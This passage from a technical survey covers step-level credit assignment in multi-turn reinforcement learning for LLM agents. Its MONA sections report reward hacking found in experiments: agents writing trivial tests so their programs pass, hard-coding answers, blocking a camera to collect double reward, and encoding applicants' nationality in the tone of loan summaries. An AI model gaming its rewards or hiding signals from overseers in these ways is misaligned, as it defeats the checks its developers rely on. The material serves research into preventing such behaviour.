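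Chen and colleagues define a task as *one-step recoverable* if the best policy's advantages always lie between $-1$ and 0. This definition is too weak to justify training on immediate rewards. In the inspect-or-guess task, if the behaviour at the second step stays fixed, the best policy always inspects, and guessing has an advantage of $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. The task meets the definition, but training on immediate rewards still teaches the agent to guess. The method needs the stronger condition that the later returns of the model being trained don't depend on the current action. This condition might not hold for a real model, which could do better on its next attempt if the current one reveals where the bug is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some histories, such as those with misleading feedback, are not recoverable in one step.

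They also give a theorem about the change in states, taking the return to be the average reward per step. If the KL divergence between the trained policy and a reference model is at most $\eta$ in every state, the policy that is best on the reference model's states falls short of the best policy within that limit by at most a constant times $T\sqrt{\eta}$. This limits the harm but doesn't show that training helps. The KL divergence over a whole trajectory is at most $T\eta$, so the reference model itself falls short of the best such policy by at most $\sqrt{T\eta/2}$. Since this is smaller than $T\sqrt{\eta}$, a model with no further training meets the same kind of guarantee.

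COBALT's results are more encouraging than the theorem. The method collects attempts of up to three turns from a fine-tuned reference model, keeps those with at least one correct program, and trains the model to write the next program from each partial history. On LiveCodeBench (175 recent programming problems), this training raised Qwen3-8B's score after several rounds of feedback from 32.3% to 38.5%, compared with 34.7% for fine-tuning on first attempts alone. After three rounds of feedback, COBALT scored 34.9%, while two methods that trained on full multi-turn attempts scored 30.5% and 33.1%. Chen and colleagues caution that those methods used different training data and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of single-step training.

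COBALT also improved results where recovery was rare. On problems where fewer than a quarter of the reference model's attempts contained a correct program, success rose from 2.1% to 7.9%. The gain was largest on problems where between a quarter and half of the attempts contained one, with success rising from 30.1% to 57.4%.

Stored histories have the advantage that developers can edit them. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two tests so that the feedback was sometimes wrong. A model trained with ordinary COBALT followed the false feedback, and its success rate on these problems fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight rounds. A second model, whose training included histories with false feedback, improved by 2.8 points to 50.5%. It did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, possibly because it had become more reluctant to act on correct feedback.

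### Rewards for agreeing with an expert

If the stored states come from a good expert, the training system can reward the agent for choosing the same action as the expert. The agent gets this reward immediately, but the reward still reflects long-run effects because the expert takes later steps into account when choosing. For example, if the expert inspects the log, the agent gets a reward of 1 for inspecting it and 0 for guessing, which ranks the two actions correctly.

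Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, a paper from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), analyse this method for planning tasks. Let $P_t^\pi(s_t)$ be the probability that a policy finishes the task from state $s_t$ in the fewest possible steps. For a model $\pi_{\text{new}}$ trained with GRPO on single steps and its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the theorem states that

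$$P_t^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s_t) \;\ge\; P_t^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t) - 4\delta\,(T_{\text{exp}} - t),$$

where $T_{\text{exp}}$ is the length of the expert's trajectory. The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and that there is exactly one shortest way to succeed. It also assumes that every state the agent meets has a counterpart in the training data where the expert takes the same action. In these two states, any policy's action probabilities must differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance.

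In a deterministic environment, for example, the agent finishes in the fewest steps only if it chooses the expert's action every time. If it does so with probability 0.90 at each of ten steps, it succeeds in the minimum number of steps 35% of the time. At 0.95 per step, this rises to 60%. The theorem guarantees only that success doesn't fall by more than the penalty. For a ten-step task, the penalty reaches 1 at $\delta = 0.025$, and beyond that the bound gives no information. The theorem also doesn't count attempts that succeed by a longer route, so it can't show whether the agent recovers from mistakes.

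In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to prepare food in a simulated kitchen from about 100 successful trajectories per task, generated by a 70-billion-parameter expert model. The team kept only trajectories with the minimum number of steps.

| Task | Expert | After imitation | After single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 53% | 30% | 73% |
| Cheeseburger | 73% | 57% | 70% |
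| Double cheeseburger | 20% | 13% | 30% |

The small model can outperform the expert because it learned only from the expert's best attempts. When Hu and colleagues replaced half of the expert's actions with worse ones that still led to success, the score on the burger task fell from 73% to 50%, still above the score for imitation alone. Each test used ten new kitchen layouts in three trials. Hu and colleagues didn't compare the method with reinforcement learning on full trajectories, so the results show that single-step training can improve an imitator, but not that it matches multi-step training.

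*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) also samples one agent action at each expert state. One version of the method then treats the expert's action as better than the agent's. This can penalise a different action that works equally well, and it does not directly train the agent to do better than the expert.

### A judge for each step

Another model can score an action without needing an expert's answer. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this method called SWiRL. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model first generates trajectories using a search engine or a calculator, including 50,000 for 10,000 questions that require several searches. SWiRL splits each trajectory into steps. During training, the model generates a new action from each stored state, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores the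 action based on the history. The objective is the expected score over the stored states.

These states come from the model rather than an expert, so before filtering and the first update they follow the agent's own state distribution. The weight on each step is close to an advantage if the judge's scores reflect how much a search helps later steps. Scores that favour answers that merely sound good train the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

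SWiRL worked best when trained only on trajectories in which the judge found every step reasonable, whether or not the final answer was correct. Training on HotPotQA raised accuracy on that benchmark from 58.6% to 67.8%, and on MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several searches, from 35.4% to 43.6%. It also raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by a relative 16.9%, which suggests that the model learned more than how to search. These gains are measured against the base model, so they don't show how much that model would have gained from training on full trajectories.

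### Full trajectories and single steps in ML-Agent

ML-Agent includes such a comparison. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same imitation model for 39 updates each. One copy generated single actions from stored states, and the other ran full trajectories with standard PPO. The paper reports the average improvement over the score of each task's initial script.

| Training | Three training tasks | Ten new tasks |
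|---|---|---|
| Single steps from stored states | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| Full trajectories | 10.7% | 2.9% |

Single-step training also took much less processor time. With batches of 256, the 39 updates amount to one pass over the 10,000 stored states. The expert trajectories cost about $214, imitation about $79 and single-step training about $29. Both versions needed the expert trajectories for imitation, so the stored states added no collection cost.

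This is good evidence that single-step training is more efficient over a short run, but it doesn't show which method eventually produces the better policy. Gradients from full trajectories are noisier, and the full-trajectory version was improving slowly, so it might have caught up with more updates. The large gap on new tasks also depends heavily on two of the ten. Scores for identifying whales in photographs and cleaning up scanned documents improved by 72.9% and 52.4%, which together make up 79% of the total improvement. For six of the other eight tasks, the improvement was below 2%.

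The reward probably helped too. A successful edit immediately earns the improvement it makes, so an agent can do well by looking for the best next edit. With a reward only at the end, actions from earlier stored states would earn nothing, and single-step training would have little to learn from. The variety of tasks also mattered. Reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks improved results on new tasks by an average of about 3%, 6% and 16% respectively, compared with almost nothing for the imitation model.

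### Stored screens for graphical-interface agents

Agents that operate phones from screenshots provide a clearer test of what stored states leave out. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded demonstrations in several ways. In the *offline* version, the model predicts one action at a time from a history of the expert's actions. In the *semi-online* version, it still sees the expert's recorded screens, but the history contains its own earlier reasoning and actions.

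The recording can supply the next screen only if the agent's action matches the expert's. If it doesn't, a patch replaces the agent's action with the expert's so the attempt can continue. Each step earns up to 1 point: 0.1 for the correct format, 0.4 for the correct type of action and 0.5 for an exact match. The semi-online version also gives each action credit for later rewards, up to the first step where the agent's action differs from the expert's.

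The table gives success rates on AndroidWorld, which has 116 live phone tasks, and on a set of 150 web tasks. The last column shows how often the model chooses the right action given a correct history.

| Training | AndroidWorld | Web tasks | Single-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 28.8% | 52.7% |
| Imitation | 21.7% | 28.5% | 56.1% |
| Offline single steps | 15.7% | 19.8% | 59.0% |
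| Semi-online | 30.4% | 36.3% | 66.8% |
| Imitation, then semi-online | 34.0% | 40.2% | 68.2% |

Offline training raised the model's single-step accuracy by more than 6 points, but the model solved only about one more AndroidWorld task and did worse on the web tasks. A model can therefore get better at choosing actions in the expert's states without getting better at whole tasks. Across models, single-step accuracy explained only 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld scores, while a test that kept the model's own history and stopped at the first mismatch explained 93%.

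The semi-online version changes both the histories and the weights, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. In a further test of different discount factors, performance was best at $\gamma = 0.5$ and worst at $\gamma = 0$, where an action gets no credit for later steps. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent has to read a receipt in one app and type its contents into a file in another. Writing down the date and amount earns no reward at that step but makes a later action possible. The model with imitation and semi-online training kept the details through 12 steps, while the offline model ended the task too early.

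Access to later states also mattered. With 1,000 training demonstrations, AndroidWorld success was 30.0% when each attempt ended at the first mismatch and 34.0% when the patch could correct one mismatch. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) builds on this approach by giving each step finer credit that takes the final outcome into account. In semi-online training, the agent still never sees the screen that its own wrong action would have produced, so it can't practise recovering from the mistake.

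## Trajectory return and the quality of single steps

After training on stored screens, Lu and colleagues' phone agent chose better single actions but solved hardly any more tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, where they compared models before and after training on whole-trajectory returns. The trained models completed more tasks, although their single actions were on average no better.

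### Two models in the same states

The main comparison uses Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on tasks where a program can score each action separately. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent has ten turns to submit a program, read the unit-test results and revise it. An action's score is the share of tests its program passes. In FrozenLake, the agent has 70 moves to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. An action's score is $Q^*$, its value if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$.

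Zhu and colleagues took half of the test states from the untrained model's attempts and half from the trained model's. Each model wrote 16 actions in each state, and the researchers compared the average scores. They also used a separate set of states that came just after an error. In FrozenLake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it was a smaller model's edit that made the program pass fewer tests.

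| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model's actions scored higher | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks completed after an error, untrained model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed after an error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

These errors are artificial, but the result was similar for errors the models made themselves. In BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, both models continued from 191 attempts that contained a failed tool call. The trained model's next action corrected the call in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

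Zhu and colleagues repeatedly tested the DeepCoder-MT model on a fixed set of 512 states during training. The trajectory reward gradually rose by 0.331, while the average score of single actions gradually fell by 0.097.

### Why step scores can fall while the return rises

The policy gradient weights each action by its advantage under the current policy, in the states that this policy visits. In DeepCoder-MT, the unit-test score measures a draft as it stands, but its advantage depends on how likely the agent is to succeed eventually. Suppose one draft passes 60% of the tests and leads to success half the time. Another passes 40%, but its failures show clearly where the bug is, and the agent goes on to succeed 70% of the time. Training on the return favours the second draft, even though it passes fewer tests.

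In FrozenLake, $Q^*$ assumes that the agent makes no further mistakes. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the agent can take a five-move route past three holes or a nine-move route past none. $Q^*$ is $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ for the short route and $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$ for the long one. But if the agent has a 10% chance of falling into each hole it passes, it survives the short route only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. An agent whose reward doesn't depend on when it arrives should take the long route, but the test would count this as a worse action.

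Learning to recover from mistakes also weakens the training signal to avoid them. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time after a good action and 20% of the time after a bad one. If training raises the success rate after a bad action to 60%, the difference between the action values falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the gradient for that choice shrinks to a third of its size. This can explain why single actions stop improving, but not why they get worse.

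They can get worse because all states share the same parameters, so an update that helps after errors can hurt performance in other states. The return still rises if the gains outweigh the losses. For example, if 80% of DeepCoder-MT attempts contained an error, raising the success rate after errors from 22.9% to 38.5% would add 12.5 percentage points to the overall success rate. The 512 states in the training test also all came from the untrained model's attempts, so the trained model may rarely reach some of them.

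The results are therefore consistent with the derivation, but they don't show which of these effects caused them. A more direct test would start from the same state, take either one model's action or the other's, and compare how often the trained model then completes the task.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mainly makes the model better at combining plausible actions into long attempts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model gave the trained model's actions an average negative log-likelihood of 12.2, close to the 10.3 for its own. But the log probability ratio between the two models reached about 228 over the trained model's whole successful attempts. This comparison is limited because only the ratio for whole attempts includes the reasoning text, so some of the difference may come from how the trained model reasons.

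### Fewer steps, smaller gains

An agent that relies on correcting its mistakes needs enough steps to do so. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the step budget and told the models how many steps they had left. The table shows Qwen3-4B's pass@8, the percentage of tasks with at least one success in eight attempts. BudgetMix is their proposed remedy, a change to training.

| Task and full budget | Steps allowed | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
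|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| FrozenLake, 70 | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| BFCL, 24 | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the steps, ordinary training gave no advantage on any of the four tasks. Some FrozenLake and BFCL problems are impossible with so few steps, but this can't explain the result for DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL (database queries), where an agent could in principle solve every problem in one turn.

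BudgetMix draws a budget for each group of attempts, from 10% to 100% of the maximum in steps of 10%, and includes it in the prompt. Attempts that run out of steps get a reward of zero. If $J_B$ is the expected return with a budget of $B$ steps, the objective is

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[J_B(\theta)\big].$$

This is still the return of a whole trajectory, with the budget as part of the starting state, so the form of the step-level gradient doesn't change. A smaller budget does change the advantages. Suppose that with ten turns the agent succeeds 80% of the time after a good first draft and 60% after a bad one, but with three turns it succeeds 60% and 10% of the time. The difference grows from 20 to 50 percentage points, so training puts more weight on getting the first draft right.

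BudgetMix raised pass@8 by 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget and by about 1.3 points at the full budget, averaged over two model sizes, four tasks and three training algorithms. The scores of single actions stayed stable or rose slightly during training. Models with ordinary training always saw the maximum budget in their prompts, so they had no practice adapting to a smaller one, which may explain part of the gain at small budgets.

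Better step rewards can also help. On FrozenLake, models that received exact $Q^*$ values as rewards kept their advantage at small budgets, and so did models trained with GiGPO. But on BFCL, where nobody can compute exact values, GiGPO and PPO did about as badly as GRPO at small budgets. Zhu and colleagues warn that this matters most for actions an agent can't undo, such as financial transactions or changes to a database. A higher success rate doesn't show that such an agent makes fewer mistakes along the way.

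### Leaving out future rewards on purpose

Because the return includes later rewards, an agent also gets credit for actions that make those rewards easier to obtain. If the reward is flawed, this can lead to *reward hacking*, where the agent scores well in a way its developers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls it *multi-step* reward hacking when it requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected.

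Their method, *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, gives an action no credit for later rewards. An overseer instead judges how useful the action is likely to be in the long run. The two objectives for an action in state $s_t$ are

$$\text{Ordinary training:} \quad \max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t, a) + \sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k\right]$$

$$\text{MONA:} \quad \max_a\; \big[r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)\big]$$

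Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not base the approval on what actually happens after the action. The sum $r^I + r^A$ replaces $Q$ in the policy gradient. The training code can do this by cutting each attempt into one-step episodes and adding the overseer's approval to each step's reward.

In the inspect-or-guess task, an overseer who predicts the later rewards correctly brings the totals to 0.8 for inspecting and 0.5 for guessing, so the agent learns to inspect. If the task also includes an action that tampers with the grader, earns nothing immediately and guarantees a reward of 1 at the next step, ordinary training teaches the agent to choose it because its value is 1. Under MONA, the action's only reward is the overseer's approval, so the agent learns to inspect as long as the overseer rates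 the action below 0.8, whether or not the overseer recognises it as tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues also use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it does have an incentive to influence the overseer's current judgment. The theorem describes what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model may have learned to plan ahead before this training, or an action that prepares an exploit may happen to look good to the overseer.

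### Writing tests that are too easy

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which another copy of the model scored from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The test score had a weight of 0.1 relative to the program's reward. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

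After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, all ten tests used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later the agent switched to writing programs that returned a constant. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent kept improving on those tests and solved the sorting problem correctly.

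Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the program's reward affected the first step. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the program then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ignoring the small penalty for long programs, the first step's return under ordinary training is $0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79$ for thorough tests and $0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08$ for trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step's return is 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so training favours thorough tests.

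The example depends on the thorough tests getting a slightly higher score. In *43*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) objected to David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, that a trivial test can be perfectly correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give the agent no reason to write better ones. Lindner agreed that training would then favor neither kind of test, but thought that the model used as a grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions covered only correctness. The team didn't test a grader that checked correctness alone. Lindner considers a biased grader realistic because a person would also find ten identical tests strange.

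### Blocking a camera

The grid-world experiment, Camera Dropbox, has more steps. An agent on a 4×4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and an attempt can last at most 50 moves. If the agent first uses a box to block the camera, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn almost twice as much. MONA's approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended.

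Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original team released for its PPO experiments:

| Behaviour | Ordinary PPO | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

This confirms the published result from the stored data but doesn't rerun the full experiment. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy learned the intended behaviour. This shows that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

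The experiment also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With longer horizons, the agent blocked the camera more often. But when random noise made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. At some intermediate horizons, it did the task despite the noise and without exploiting the camera.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and another that of the exploit, and the difference between them was the reward. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. The approval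 also relied on a classifier trained to recognise the exploit, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

MONA agents can become better than their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the best MONA policy does at least as well as the expert, and is optimal if the expert's policy is optimal. This holds because always choosing the action with the highest $Q$ under a policy does at least as well as following that policy.

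But a MONA agent won't learn to prefer an action whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee. If the overseer in the inspect-or-guess task expects only 0.4 after inspecting, the totals are 0.4 for inspecting and 0.5 for guessing, so the agent learns to guess. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant, so a program trained on their approval would probably not have learned to play it.

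Lindner replies that people can often recognise a good research proposal that they couldn't have written themselves, so an agent trained on their approval could still become much better than they are. Filan points out that Lee took Move 37 seriously as soon as he saw it, and suggests measuring how much this kind of training limits an agent by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. In their 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first, and saw MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

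### Exploits within a single step

An agent can also exploit its reward in one step, and MONA does not prevent this. In the coding experiment, some programs contained a separate if-statement for each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. Lindner argues that such exploits are easier to detect because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer. This is only true if the steps are small enough. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can still evaluate accurately, which may be very small for a highly capable agent.

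Training on longer conversations doesn't remove these exploits either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model talks to simulated patients and a reward model scores each reply. The model learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once, whether training used single replies or the average score of up to four.

### When approval depends on outcomes

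Checking what happens after each action is the natural way to improve an overseer's foresight, but it can bring multi-step reward hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with simulated loan applications. An agent first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of $+1$ for a correct decision and $-1$ for a wrong one, the best average reward without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

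The ordinary agent scored higher than this by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications, its reward dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The team then based the approval on outcomes. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because this led the frozen model to the rewarded decision. Using a separate model for the later step removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but the agent was still rewarded for steering the other model.

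An overseer can cause the same problem without running anything. Filan raises an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that people who imagine the future may approve of an outcome that only looks good. The dangerous case is an overseer who correctly predicts a high reward but doesn't see that it will come from an exploit. For example, an overseer might see that an agent's proposed company structure will be profitable, but not that the profits will come from fraud. Lindner accepts this could happen, especially if approval comes from a prediction market whose traders care only about the final reward, but he thinks it unlikely for a person who imagines each step along the way.

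This conflicts with the usual aim of step-level credit. Critics trained on returns, new attempts from intermediate states and comparisons of matching states all estimate how an action affects the final reward. The more accurate these estimates are, the closer $r^I + r^A$ comes to $Q$. If the approval equals the expected future return under the agent's own policy, MONA has the same gradient as ordinary training and the same incentive to exploit the reward.
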